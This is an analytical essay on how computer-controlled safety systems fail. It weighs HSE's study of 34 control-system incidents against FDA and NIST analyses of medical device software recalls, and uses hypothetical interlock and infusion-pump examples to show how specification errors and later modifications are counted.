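# Why long-lived computer-controlled systems fail, and how much of it comes from specifications and later changes

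## Control systems, their life cycle and the vocabulary of failure

A control system is equipment, usually with software, that senses the state of a machine or process and acts on it. A thermostat is a small one, and larger ones run chemical plants, railway signals, aircraft, infusion pumps and the cooling of data centres. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides a control system into sensors, which take readings; logic, which works out a response; and actuators, which carry it out. The power supply is also part of the system if a safety function depends on it.

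Until the 1980s, safety equipment mostly used electromechanical relays for its logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they should be trusted with safety. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists their objections. One was that a software fault could stay hidden for years until a particular operating condition exposed it. Another was that software is easy to change, and each change might add a fault. Industry adopted the controllers anyway, and in 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Both objections still matter because the equipment is operated and modified for 10 to 30 years, and sometimes longer, according to Lundteigen.

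### A guard door, from specification to modification

Lundteigen illustrates a hazard with a household washing machine. If the door opens while the drum is turning, the result can range from water on the floor to crushed or cut fingers. A hypothetical industrial version is a spin dryer with a heavy drum behind a guard door. It has an interlock, a device that blocks an action while that action would be dangerous. The interlock consists of a switch that senses whether the door is shut, a small computer, a lock on the door, and a motor drive, the electronics that power the motor. The motor must not start while the door is open, and the door must not open while the drum is moving.

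Bell, an HSE engineer writing in the International Labour Organization's safety encyclopaedia (1998), names five phases in the life of a control system: specification, design and implementation, installation and commissioning, operation and maintenance, and changes after commissioning. IEC 61508 has sixteen, mostly because it divides the same work more finely.

The specification states what the system must do, under what conditions, and how dependably. To write it, people first work out what could hurt someone, how often and how badly. For process plants, a sister standard to IEC 61508 requires the specification to include more than two dozen kinds of entry, including the safe state, the response time, the rules for bypassing the system and the extremes of temperature and humidity. The writer of the dryer's specification learns that the drum takes 12 seconds to stop, adds a margin, and writes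 that the door shall stay locked for 20 seconds after someone presses stop. The 20 seconds is meant to keep the door locked until the drum is still, and at the time of writing it is long enough to do so.

During design, engineers choose the parts and write the program. They implement the 20 seconds as a timer. A sensor on the drum would cost more, and the specification does not require one.

Commissioning covers the installation checks and tests done before the builders hand the system over for use. A tester runs the drum to full speed and presses stop. The drum stops after 12 seconds and the lock releases at 20. The interlock passes because it does what the specification requires. Such a test checks the system against the specification, so it is unlikely to expose a mistake in the specification itself. This is one reason to accept Bell's remark that testing a computer is necessary but not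 sufficient.

Operation and maintenance follow, for five uneventful years. Staff check the lock every month and replace a worn door switch.

Then the motor drive burns out, and because the manufacturer no longer sells that model, a technician fits its successor. The old drive braked the drum electrically, but the new one, as delivered, lets it coast to a stop. The dryer does nearly all its work at half speed. The drum now takes about 18 seconds to stop from that speed and 35 seconds from full speed. The technician tests the machine at half speed, sees that the drum has stopped by the time the door unlocks, and signs off the job.

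This is a modification, meaning any change to a system's software, hardware, settings or procedures after commissioning. According to Lundteigen, a team should first look for any way the change could compromise safety, and the work should often return to an earlier phase, sometimes as far back as the original hazard analysis. Nobody does that for the dryer, probably because replacing a dead part feels like a repair.

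Eight months later, the factory takes on a product that needs full speed. An operator presses stop, waits for the lock to click, opens the door and reaches into the drum, which will keep turning for another 15 seconds.

### Fault, trigger and failure

A fault is a defect in a system, which may go unnoticed until some condition activates it. The dryer's fault is a 20-second timer on a machine that can need 35 seconds to stop. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what people require of it, such as the lock releasing while the drum is moving. The trigger is the event that activates the fault and starts the failure, in this case the first stop from full speed after the repair. The fault exists because someone changed the drive and nobody rechecked the timer, and this reason is distinct from the fault, the failure and the trigger. The injury is also distinct from the failure,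 since the lock would have failed in the same way if the operator had been elsewhere, though nobody would have noticed.

People use "cause" for both the event that triggers an accident and the reason behind the fault. The same accident could be correctly attributed to running a machine at full speed (the trigger) or to changing its drive (the reason behind the fault). A table of causes that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

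Every failure requires at least one fault, but many faults never cause a failure, as Hatton (2001) explains in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*. For example, a mistake in code that the computer can never reach cannot cause one. Hatton cites a 1984 study by Ed Adams at IBM, in which around 2% of the faults accounted for most of the observed failures and about a third effectively never caused one. The number of defects found in code review can therefore suggest a very different level of reliability from the number of accidents in the field, even if both counts are accurate.

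For the same reason, a service record without failures is weaker evidence than it looks. The dryer ran for eight months after the repair without failing, but at half speed.

### Random and systematic failure

Bell divides failures into two classes. Random hardware failures, such as the burnt-out drive, come from the ordinary degradation of parts, as contacts corrode, springs weaken and insulation breaks down. These mechanisms work at different rates in different components, and even new components differ slightly, so nobody can predict when a given one will fail. Across a large population, though, the failure rate is fairly steady, and engineers can estimate it.

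A systematic failure results from an error in specification, design, operation or change, rather than from wear, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Every time the dryer is stopped from full speed, its lock will release while the drum is still moving, whether its parts are new or old, until somebody changes the timer or restores the brake.

This sort of repetition happens in real systems. Hatton describes an Airbus A320 flight in August 1988 on which the crew had trouble lowering the landing gear and flew three low passes so that controllers could look at the wheels. Meanwhile, the cockpit display showed a series of warnings, the last of them for a non-existent fire in the toilets. At least one more incident followed that November, and a fix was not ready for another nine months.

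The usual defences against random failure do little against systematic failure. For example, if one door switch fails to report an open door once in 1,000 openings, two independent switches will both fail about once in a million. But a second computer with the same 20-second timer will release the lock at the same moment as the first. Bell writes that in duplicated systems generally, an error in the software specification can make all the copies fail together. Designers sometimes have a second team build the second channel with different technology, hoping the two teams will make different mistakes. Bell doubts this works for software, arguing that most mistakes are in the specification, which both teams would share.

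Reliability figures also leave out mistakes in the specification. IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function in frequent use, such as a guard door, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or roughly 114 years of continuous running. Engineers can support such a figure with data on how often switches and relays fail, but they cannot readily do the same for specification mistakes. Bell says the failure probability of a complex system that contains software is difficult, and often impossible, to quantify, so assurance has relied on procedures such as reviews, coding rules, tests and change control. The dryer's hardware could comfortably meet the level 2 figure while its interlock failed several times a day.

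Bell defines a systematic failure as any failure that does not arise from random hardware failure. The class therefore includes specification errors, software faults, bad installation, operator error and botched maintenance, which have little else in common. A finding that most failures are systematic is partly a result of how broad the class is, so it is more useful to ask how failures divide among these causes.

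### Why software can get worse without wearing out

Running a program does not wear it out. The dryer's timer routine executes the same instructions on its ten-millionth run as on its first. The memory chip that holds the routine can decay, but that is a hardware failure, and a fresh copy of the program fixes it.

A software-based system sometimes becomes more reliable with age, because each failure that engineers diagnose lets them remove a fault. Improvement is not guaranteed, however, because reliability depends on how the program interacts with everything around it, and very little of that stays the same for 20 years.

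Programmers change the code. One might add a cleaning mode that turns the drum slowly with the door open, and the mode might stay on after the door shuts. Even corrections can be faulty, as one in seven was in experiments that Hatton cites. People also change settings, often less formally than they change code. A supervisor who finds the 20-second wait tedious might cut it to 14 seconds, which on the original machine would have reduced the margin from eight seconds to two without any change to the code.

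Hardware gets replaced, as it did when the drive burned out. Even a replacement of the same model may behave differently, since Bell notes that microprocessors can vary subtly between batches. People also put the machine to new uses. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, argues that a system's safety depends on its environment as well as its own properties, and he includes the operating, legal and maintenance environments along with the physical one. The move to full speed was a change of this kind, and no one altered the interlock that day.

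"Ageing" is a loose word for what happens to software, because time itself does no damage. Differences build up between the current system and its designers' original assumptions, many of which nobody wrote down.

### One accident, several causes

Better work in almost any phase would have prevented the dryer injury, so the blame does not belong to one phase alone. The specification gave a time in seconds where it should have given a condition. The designers could have questioned this or fitted a sensor. The technician changed the drive without checking what depended on it. The monthly maintenance check covered the lock but not the drum, and nobody told the operators that full speed had changed.

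Steve Shaw, an HSE inspector, told a conference about a study of around 100 serious incidents. The Society of Operations Engineers (SOE) reported his first conclusion, that there is always more than one cause.

Anyone who wants a percentage for each cause therefore needs a rule for choosing among several, and the result depends heavily on that rule. The dryer accident is a specification error if the rule is "the earliest phase at which someone could have prevented it", but a modification error if the rule is "the last change before the failure". HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* defines a root cause as the failing from which all the others spring, and describes root causes as generally failings of management, planning or organisation. By that definition, the root cause might be the factory's lack of a procedure for approving replacement parts, which is not a fault in any one phase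 of the interlock's life. A researcher with ten accidents like this one could report 100% specification errors or 100% modification errors, depending on the rule. If the researcher records every contributing cause instead, the percentages add up to well over 100.

Some failures also go uncounted or get misclassified because nobody finds the fault. A computer that crashes and restarts may keep no record of what happened, and Hatton warns against treating the lack of a diagnosis as proof that the software worked.

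This bears on two figures that seem to conflict. Bell cites an HSE analysis of 34 control-system incidents in which 60% of the failures had been "built in" before the system entered use, while the FDA, the American medical-device regulator, attributed 192 of 242 software-related recalls to changes made after the product's first release. Factory controls and medical devices may fail differently, or the two bodies may have counted different things.

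Once the counting rules are clear, we can ask how large the shares of failures from specification errors and from later changes are, and whether those shares carry over to AI systems. The categories are harder to apply to AI systems. Lundteigen observes that an AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data, which leaves an investigator with no written sentence, like the one about 20 seconds, to check for errors.

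## The Health and Safety Executive's study of 34 control-system incidents

The 34 incidents that Bell cites come from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet for people who use, design, make or install control systems. HSE published the first edition in 1995. For the second edition, it revised the references and adjusted some guidance to newer law and standards but did not change the incident analysis, so all the figures are for failures from 1995 or earlier.

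### How HSE chose and classified the incidents

The booklet grew out of an internal HSE report. Jones, who then worked in HSE's technology division, gave an early account of the work in *Computers in Chemical Plant* around the start of 1991. HSE specialists who assessed computerised plants had already listed concerns, including vague specifications, out-of-date diagrams and poor workmanship. With these concerns in mind, inspectors began collecting data on accidents and incidents that came to their attention, rather than on a random sample.

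According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), HSE describes 12 of the 34 incidents in detail and summarises the other 22, giving their primary and secondary causes. The detailed cases include fatal crushing, amputation, a microwave injury, gas releases, an acid spill, a drilling rig that listed and a radiation shield that malfunctioned.

HSE gave each incident one primary cause, and only that cause counts towards the percentages. The categories are the five life-cycle phases that Bell uses. *Design and implementation of safety systems* (Hodgins, 2024) divides the specification category into functional requirements and safety integrity requirements. It includes operators' actions under operation and maintenance, and modification, retrofit and decommissioning under changes after commissioning.

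| Phase of the primary cause | Incidents | Published share | 95% interval | Jones's early figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% | 28.9% to 60.5% | functional over 10%, integrity over 30% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20% | 10.3% to 36.8% | modification over 10%, decommissioning over 1% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% | 6.4% to 30.1% | over 10% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% | 6.4% to 30.1% | operation over 5%, maintenance over 15% |
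| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% | 1.6% to 19.1% | over 5% |

The counts follow from the percentages, since no other whole numbers out of 34 fit. (Seven of 34 is 20.6%, which would normally round to 21%. HSE presumably printed 20% so that the column would add up to 100.)

Hodgins gets the often-quoted figure of 60% for failures built in before operation by adding specification and design, which together make up 59%. Installation and commissioning also come before operation, and including them raises the share to 22 of 34, or 65%.

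Jones's figures come from an early group of reports. They are rough lower bounds and may be shares of all causes rather than of incidents. They agree with the final figures on specification but less well on the later phases. Maintenance alone accounted for over 15% in the early group, whereas operation and maintenance together account for 15% in the final one. One incident in 34 is about three percentage points, so adding a few new cases or reclassifying a few old ones could explain the difference.

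The scheme also has no category for random hardware failure. If a relay welds shut and causes a fatal accident, the classifier still has to assign the incident to a phase, perhaps specification, because nobody asked for a backup relay, or maintenance, because nobody tested the old one. Hodgins writes that HSE's analysis showed most failures were systematic rather than equipment failures. That may well be true, but these percentages can't establish it, because every incident had to be assigned to some phase of human work.

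### Two kinds of specification error

A functional requirement states what the system must do. The spin dryer's 20-second lock was a faulty functional requirement. Jones says the typical evidence of this kind of error is an unrecognised hazard.

O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes an incident at a plant that used its ordinary water supply for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff brought in another supply. One day someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm worked as designed, but its designers had made it detect low pressure when they needed it to detect that the water was unavailable, because they assumed the two were the same.

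A safety integrity requirement specifies how dependably the system must do its job. Suppose the dryer's specification correctly requires that the motor not start while the door is open, but sets no limit on how often this protection may fail. The designers fit one door switch. After some years its contact sticks in the "shut" position, and the motor starts with the door open. The program worked as written, but the specification lacked a requirement strict enough to make the designers add a second switch, or some other safeguard that would work when the first one failed.

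HSE classes a safety function as operating in "low demand mode" if it has to act no more than once a year. A fault in such a function can go unnoticed for a long time, until someone needs the protection and finds it missing.

In Jones's early figures, integrity errors outnumbered functional ones by about three to one, and the evidence Jones lists for the integrity errors is a lack of backup and safety devices. If the same ratio held in the final study, about 11 of the 15 specification incidents were integrity errors and four were functional ones, so the typical specification error was a missing safeguard. The 44% figure therefore overstates the share of systems that correctly carried out a mistaken instruction, perhaps fourfold.

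### The shield door

One of the detailed cases concerns a door that shields people from radiation. The door had an interlock to keep it shut while a radioactive source was behind it. Three separate changes together defeated the interlock, including a temporary software modification that somebody had made and then forgotten.

In this simplified, hypothetical example, three changes together can cause a failure that one alone cannot. A door opens only if three checks all allow it. The program consults its record of where the source is. A radiation monitor cuts power to the door motor when its reading is high. A switch on the transport trolley also cuts the power unless the trolley is parked at the far end of the cell.

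During a repair, with the cell empty, an engineer needs to open and close the door repeatedly, so they change the program to skip its check. They intend to restore the check afterwards but don't. Months later, a technician replaces the radiation monitor with a model whose threshold is set too high. The trolley switch still works and keeps the door shut when a source is behind it, so a test of the door as a whole passes. Then a third person fits a longer trolley, which presses the switch wherever it stands, and nothing is left to stop the door from opening when a source is behind it.

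The third person may have been quite careful. The drawings show two other checks, either of which would have been enough. Each of the three checks can be working or not, which makes eight combinations, and the door can open onto a source in only one of them. Trying the door gives the same result in the other seven, so to find the first two faults, someone would have had to test each check with the others disabled.

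A temporary software change is especially easy to lose track of in this way. The next person who opens the cabinet can see a wire clipped across two terminals, but not a skipped line in a program, and people rarely update drawings for a change they expect to remove within a few days.

The Independent reported that BNFL, the operator of the Sellafield nuclear site, discovered a similar override there in April 1992. Someone had overridden an interlock meant to prevent a heavy shielding door from being opened inadvertently while a flask of vitrified waste (radioactive waste cast into glass) stood behind it. BNFL caught the error in time and nobody was exposed. The newspaper also quoted a comparison with an incident at the site's vitrification plant on 15 September 1991. HSE does not name the site in its shield-door case, which may be a different event.

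The study counts each incident once, even if several changes contributed to it, so the seven incidents attributed to changes could involve considerably more than seven bad changes. An assessor could also have classified a case like this under specification, arguing that a strict enough integrity requirement would have demanded at least one check that no software edit or trolley could affect.

### What 34 incidents can establish

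HSE cautions in the booklet that the sample is small and of low statistical significance. The intervals in the table give an idea of how small. They use Wilson's method, which finds every underlying share that would make the observed count unsurprising. With p as the observed share, n as the number of incidents and z as 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

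For specification, p is 15/34, or 0.441. The formula gives 0.447 plus or minus 0.158, which is 28.9% to 60.5%. If specification errors really caused 28.9% of all such incidents, the lower limit, a random sample of 34 would contain about ten on average, and 15 would be about the most that chance would plausibly produce. For changes after commissioning, with seven incidents, the interval is 10.3% to 36.8%.

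So the study is consistent with specification errors causing anywhere from well under a third to three-fifths of incidents, and with changes causing anywhere from a tenth to more than a third.

Even the ranking of the two largest categories is uncertain. Specification accounted for 15 of their 22 incidents and changes for seven. If the two causes were equally common, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 13% of the time. This is some evidence that specification errors were more common, but most statisticians would want more before considering the question settled.

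The intervals are also calculated as if every classification were correct. If HSE had moved four incidents from specification to changes, the two categories would have tied at 11 each. Four is not many, since the dryer and shield door incidents could easily have been put in either category. The secondary causes might show how many of the 34 incidents were hard to classify, but the percentages don't include them.

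### Which incidents reach a regulator

Wilson's method assumes a random sample, but these were incidents that inspectors heard about. Collecting more incidents in the same way would narrow the intervals without correcting for the non-random selection.

Inspectors mostly hear about failures that hurt someone or came close. Suppose the same door switch sticks on two machines, but only one has a second switch as a backup. On the machine with the backup, the motor stays off, a fitter replaces the faulty part, and HSE never learns of it. On the other, an operator loses a hand. Only the second failure enters the sample, and HSE's scheme will probably call its primary cause an inadequate integrity specification. The way incidents reached HSE therefore favours the category that came out largest, but nobody can tell by how much from the 34 incidents alone.

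Some failures from changes may be missing from the study for a related reason. When a modification goes wrong on the first day, the people who made it are often still on site and can undo it before anyone is hurt. A regulator is more likely to see the changes whose faults stayed hidden. This is speculative, but it would mean that 20% understates how often changes cause trouble.

Hindsight, like the injuries, could inflate the share of incidents blamed on specification. After almost any accident, an investigator can think of a device that would have prevented it and conclude that the specification should have required one. Jones suggests that the step-by-step method in HSE's own guidelines would have caught a significant number of the errors made before operation. That is plausible, but the investigators were judging incidents against advice their employer had already published. SOE reported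 that 75% of the roughly 100 serious incidents in a later HSE analysis were within the control of the duty holder, the organisation with legal responsibility for safety. That figure classifies incidents by who could have acted, so it can't be compared with a breakdown by life-cycle phase.

HSE also did not count how many control systems were running or how many times people had modified them, so incident rates can't be calculated from the study. If a typical plant gets one specification and 50 modifications, a 44% share for specification and 20% for changes would make each specification far more dangerous than each modification. But if most of the plants were new and not yet modified, the same shares could mean that changes were riskier.

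Finally, the equipment was old even when the second edition appeared. Jones describes it as essentially first-generation computer technology and treats remote adjustment by suppliers as a worrying novelty that requires "the utmost caution". HSE accepts that control technology advanced substantially after 1995 but maintains that the findings remain valid. This is easy to believe of the detailed lessons, since people still forget temporary changes. The percentages may not still hold, because they depend on how often people do each kind of work, and HSE added no newer incidents that could confirm them.

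### How the percentages became a standard citation

HSE wrote the booklet mainly to raise awareness, with colour illustrations and easy-to-read tables, and now offers it as a free download. The percentages suited people who taught functional safety, the engineering of such safety systems, because HSE, a regulator, had counted failures by life-cycle phase, and IEC 61508 also organises the work by phase. The figures also supported a point these teachers badly needed to make, that buying reliable components is not enough.

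Later accounts repeated the caveats less consistently. The trade notice *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'* attributes the figure to the 34 incidents in its text, but its headline refers to control-system accidents in general. FMLink gives the distribution correctly, then concludes that about three-fifths of "all control system failures" are built in before operation. The chapter in *What Went Wrong?* opens with the finding that inadequate specification was the main cause, but gives no numbers.

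IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (March 2024) described the 29-year-old booklet as one of the most cited publications on functional safety. Four months later Hodgins, a training manager at the instrument maker Endress+Hauser, repeated the figures but described the 44% as "incorrect equipment specified for the application". This changes the meaning. Choosing the wrong pressure sensor is an equipment error, but the firewater alarm's sensor measured pressure correctly. Hodgins recommends software that guides people through setting up instruments, which may prevent wrong settings but would not have revealed that the alarm was measuring the wrong thing.

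The study still supports the claim that serious control-system accidents can begin in any phase of the life cycle, and many in this collection began before the equipment was switched on. It is much weaker evidence of how failures in general are divided among the phases. However, the small sample cannot explain the gap between HSE's 20% for later changes and the 79% in the FDA's software recalls, because 79% is more than twice the upper limit of HSE's interval.

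## Medical device recalls and what a cause category measures

The 79% figure comes from FDA guidance on validating the software in medical devices. The FDA analysed 3,140 recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7%, to software. In 192 of those 242, the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its initial production and distribution. The FDA cites these numbers to show why manufacturers should validate their software, but does not explain there how it determined when each defect was introduced.

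Sampling error is a minor problem with this many cases, since Wilson's method gives an interval of 74% to 84%. The harder problem is that a second analysis of American recalls, covering many of the same years, categorized only 6% of software faults as changes.

### Two counts of many of the same recalls

*Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, by Wallace and Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, analyzes 383 software recalls from 1983 to 1997 in the FDA's database. Under American law, a recall is a manufacturer's removal or correction of a product that violates the rules the FDA enforces. It means that somebody found a fault and acted on it, possibly before it hurt anyone. None of these 383 recalls involved a death or serious injury, and some of the faults were found during final testing or installation.

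For each recall, Wallace and Kuhn had the product's name and short descriptions of the problem and its cause. They could not question the manufacturers. They could identify the type of fault in 342 cases, which they sorted into 13 classes. Logic faults accounted for 43%, calculation for 24%, change impact for 6%, data for 5% and requirements for 4%. Eight smaller classes made up the other 18%.

The two analyses probably reached different results from largely the same recalls. Of Wallace and Kuhn's 383 software recalls, 165 date from 1991 or earlier and 218 from 1992 to 1997. The FDA counted 242 from 1992 to 1998. If its count includes those 218, only 24 of its recalls are missing from Wallace and Kuhn's collection, so the collection must include at least 168 of the 192 that the FDA blamed on changes. Yet Wallace and Kuhn put only about 21 recalls from all 15 years in their change impact class.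 The two lists may not match exactly, and Wallace and Kuhn left 41 recalls unclassified, but neither problem is big enough to explain the difference.

The FDA classified faults by when they entered the software, whereas Wallace and Kuhn classified them by type. A wrong formula is a calculation fault whether a programmer wrote it for the first version or the fifth. Wallace and Kuhn remark that change impact is "not necessarily considered a fault type". They used the change impact class when a change had broken something else, for instance when working functions disappeared over several upgrades, or when a defect returned from at least two versions back. They filed a recall involving an "incorrect change to counting" under calculation, because the mistake had stayed within the counting routine. They filed other bad changes under quality assurance, when nobody had retested the modified software,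 or under configuration management, when a programmer had revised the wrong master copy. The 6% therefore covers only one kind of bad change, and it is consistent with the FDA's 79%, because those recalls could be spread across all 13 classes.

The 4% for requirements is also low because recall records seldom show where a fault began. Suppose a device misbehaves when two readings reach their limits at the same moment. The requirements may have omitted that combination, the designer may have overlooked it, or the programmer may have coded it wrongly. Wallace and Kuhn filed most cases like this under logic, and they say that more detail might move some to other classes.

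That makes 4% a minimum. They add that omission, logic and calculation faults can all begin in the requirements, and those three classes plus the requirements class come to 74%. It is implausible that every wrong formula began as a wrong requirement, but these data don't show where between 4% and 74% the true share lies.

### One recall, coded three ways

A hypothetical infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, goes on sale in 1993. A nurse types in the patient's weight in kilograms, the pump uses it to calculate the highest safe rate, and an alarm sounds if anyone sets a higher one.

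In 1995 the manufacturer releases version 2, which also accepts weights in pounds. The program should convert pounds to kilograms by dividing by 2.2, but the programmer stores 2.2 in a variable that holds only whole numbers, so the program divides by 2. For a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms), it calculates 77 kilograms and sets the alarm limit 10% too high. A year later a nurse enters a weight in pounds and sets a rate 5% above the correct limit. The alarm does not sound, but a colleague notices, and the manufacturer recalls the pump.

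| Way of classifying | Question | Code for the pump recall |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | When did the fault enter? | Change after first distribution |
| Fault type | What is wrong with the software? | Calculation |
| Trigger | What activates the fault? | Two conditions together: a weight in pounds and a rate less than 10% above the true limit |

All three codes are correct. The pump would count towards the FDA's 79% but not Wallace and Kuhn's 6%. It might also belong in their requirements class if the specification for version 2 required pounds but set no accuracy limit for the conversion, though a recall notice would be unlikely to include that detail.

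A manager deciding when to insist on a review needs the phase, a reviewer reading code needs the fault type, and a tester needs the trigger. Wallace and Kuhn's result on triggers deserves more attention than their percentages. In 109 of the recalls, the description was detailed enough to show which conditions activated the fault, and in 106 of those, one or two conditions were enough. One ventilator, for example, could fail when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. The most complicated fault needed four conditions, including that 31 days had passed and the battery was charged.

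If testing every pair of values is usually enough, a device needs far fewer tests. A device with 20 settings, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations, too many to test. But there are only 190 ways to choose two settings, and each choice has 100 combinations of values, so there are 19,000 pairs of values. Each test covers 190 of them. At least 100 tests are necessary, because each test covers only one of the 100 combinations for any two settings. Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that covers every pair in 180 tests.

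The main caveat is that the other 233 descriptions were too vague to analyse, and many gave only "software error" as the cause. Faults with simple triggers may be easier to describe, so the 109 analysed may make triggers in general look simpler than they are.

The phase assigned to a failure also depends on whether the coder follows the history of the product or of the individual system. One hospital bought its pump in 1993 and installed version 2 as an update. Another bought a pump in 1996 with version 2 already on it and has not modified it since. The FDA counted changes made after the product was first distributed, so it would attribute a fault introduced in version 2 to a later change at both hospitals. HSE, in its study of 34 incidents, counted changes made after the individual system was commissioned. By that rule, the same fault is a modification error at the first hospital and a design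 error at the second. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between HSE's 20% and the FDA's 79%, although HSE also counted hardware failures and chose its cases differently.

### The missing denominator

Suppose the 79% is exactly right. Like HSE's percentages, it can't give the risk of a single change without a count of the changes. The FDA's figures leave 50 software recalls that did not come from later changes, so the risk of one change relative to one first release is:

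(192 ÷ number of changes) ÷ (50 ÷ number of first releases) = 3.84 ÷ (changes per first release)

If manufacturers changed each product once, a change was nearly four times as likely to lead to a recall as a first release. If they made about four changes per product, the risks were equal, and if they made 20, each change was about a fifth as risky as a first release. The 79% figure is consistent with all three cases, and the FDA doesn't give the number of changes needed to choose among them. Even that number would be a crude measure, because it would count a corrected spelling on a screen the same as a rewritten dose calculation.

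The number of changes is probably large, partly because recalls lead to changes. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) examined recalls from 2006 to 2011 and found that manufacturers dealt with 80% of software recalls (623 of 778) by issuing a new version or a patch.

The 79% figure is useful for some decisions even without knowing how many changes manufacturers made in total. A regulator who wants fewer recalls can reasonably concentrate on changes, because defect-free changes would have prevented 192 of the 242 software recalls. A hospital deciding whether to install an update needs the risk per change, which can't be calculated from the 79% alone.

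The same gap affects claims about the age of devices. Medtech Insight's *‘Paradoxical’ FDA Recalls Report Credits Industry Collaboration For Improved Quality* reported that manufacturers recall older devices, those on sale for over five years, more often than newer ones. It quoted an FDA official, Steven Silverman, rejecting the idea that a device is more likely to face a recall in its first year. The underlying data are shares of recalls by age, with about 10% in the first year after authorisation. If every device stayed on sale for ten years with the same risk of recall throughout, a tenth of recalls would still fall in the first year and half after the fifth.

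Growth rates can mislead in a similar way. MD+DI's *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic* gave a consultancy's estimate that recalls attributed to "software change control" rose 214% between 2010 and 2015. The FDA's annual figures show only four such recalls in fiscal year 2010, so a 214% rise would mean about nine more. Manufacturers may also have made many more software changes in 2015 than in 2010, which would raise the number of recalls even if each change had become safer.

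### Recall counts since the 1990s

The most recent official count comes from *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO counted 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Of these, 350 (9%) were in the most serious class, in which the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Another 88% were in the next most serious class. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of recalls, and the FDA has not ordered a recall since 1992.

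GAO also puts the number of distinct devices under the FDA's oversight at more than 190,000, which works out to about four recalls per 1,000 devices a year. This denominator includes surgical masks and other products without software, and the question about changes requires a count of changes rather than products.

Recall numbers also depend on how willing manufacturers are to report. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report FY2003 to FY2012* (2014), annual recalls rose from 604 to 1,190, an increase of 97%. The increase was 27% when radiology devices and companies that inspectors had cited over their reporting were excluded. Recalls of linear accelerators, the machines that deliver radiation therapy, rose from 8 in 2010 to 65 in 2011. The machines can't have become eight times worse in a year, but the FDA had held public meetings on radiation safety in 2010, the press had covered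 the subject, and some manufacturers acknowledged that they had become more vigilant about reporting. Software caused most of the linear accelerator recalls, so more attention to this one type of machine could have raised the apparent number of software faults in devices generally.

Estimates of software's share of recalls vary with the definition. Threatpost reported an FDA figure of 24% for 2011, which came from a chart in a laboratory's annual report. David Vogel, who runs an engineering company, pointed out in Devices & Diagnostics Letter's *Expert Questions Recall Numbers, Advises Better Testing Procedures* (2012) that the report's text did not explain the chart's sources or meaning. The newsletter, however, called the figure a 24% increase. The FDA's later recall report gives 15.8% for fiscal 2011. Alemzadeh and colleagues' figures for that year come to 27%, but they cover every computer-related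 recall, including those for faulty circuits and batteries.

Counting affected devices instead of recalls can reverse the ranking of causes. Over their whole study period, Alemzadeh and colleagues attributed 64% of computer-related recalls to software and 15% to hardware. By number of devices, software's share was 19% and hardware's was 35%, because the average hardware recall covered nearly 24,000 devices and the average software recall about 3,000.

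### Whether the 79% still holds

The FDA now assigns each recall a single cause from a standard list. In fiscal years 2008 to 2012 it recorded 746 recalls with software causes. It put 676 of them under software design, 49 under software change control and 21 under the design of software used in manufacturing.

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, July 2025) tabulated a much larger set of 43,100 recalls. These involved devices that had reached the market through the 510(k) process, the FDA's route for products similar to ones already on sale. AI-enabled devices were counted separately. Of the 43,100 recalls, 3,715 had software causes, including 157 attributed in FDA records to a software design change and 126 to software change control.

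| Count | Period | Software recalls | Category for changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, validation guidance | 1992–1998 | 242 | Defect introduced by a change after first distribution | 79% |
| Wallace and Kuhn | 1983–1997 | 342 | Change impact | 6% |
| FDA, recall report | Fiscal 2008–2012 | 746 | Software change control | 7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Published 2025 | 3,715 | Software design change or software change control | 8% |

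"Change control" presumably means that a manufacturer's procedure for approving and checking changes broke down. The FDA would probably list the hypothetical pump's recall under software design, because the conversion was wrong and the agency records only one cause. An unknown number of the 3,103 recalls that Chen and colleagues list under software design could also have begun with an update. The table therefore doesn't show that the 79% was a mistake, or that manufacturers have since learned to make changes safely.

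Many records contain no useful cause. In Chen and colleagues' table, about 26% of the 43,100 recalls are marked as other, pending, unknown or still under investigation by the manufacturer. *FDA Medical Device Recalls Decoded*, a 2026 count of about 58,000 FDA records by the trade site MedDeviceGuide, lists 11.5% as under investigation, nearly twice the 5.9% attributed to software design.

So none of these later counts reproduces or tests the 79% figure. To repeat the FDA's analysis, someone would have to find the first software version that contained each defect and compare it with the first version the manufacturer sold. Chen and colleagues note that the public databases lack detailed information on software faults and on manufacturers' internal checks, so an outsider would probably need the manufacturers' help. It is unclear whether the FDA or anyone else has tried. Until someone repeats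 the analysis, the 79% is best read as one regulator's finding about devices sold in the 1990s. It is plausible for products that went through many versions, but a poor basis for estimating the share today.

The modern categories are even less informative about specifications, because neither the FDA's list of causes for fiscal 2010 to 2012 nor the 42 causes that Chen and colleagues tabulate includes a faulty requirement. The recall of a pump that correctly followed a wrong specification would probably be classified under software design or device design, as would the recall of a pump whose programmer had misread a correct specification.

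## How specification errors lead to failures

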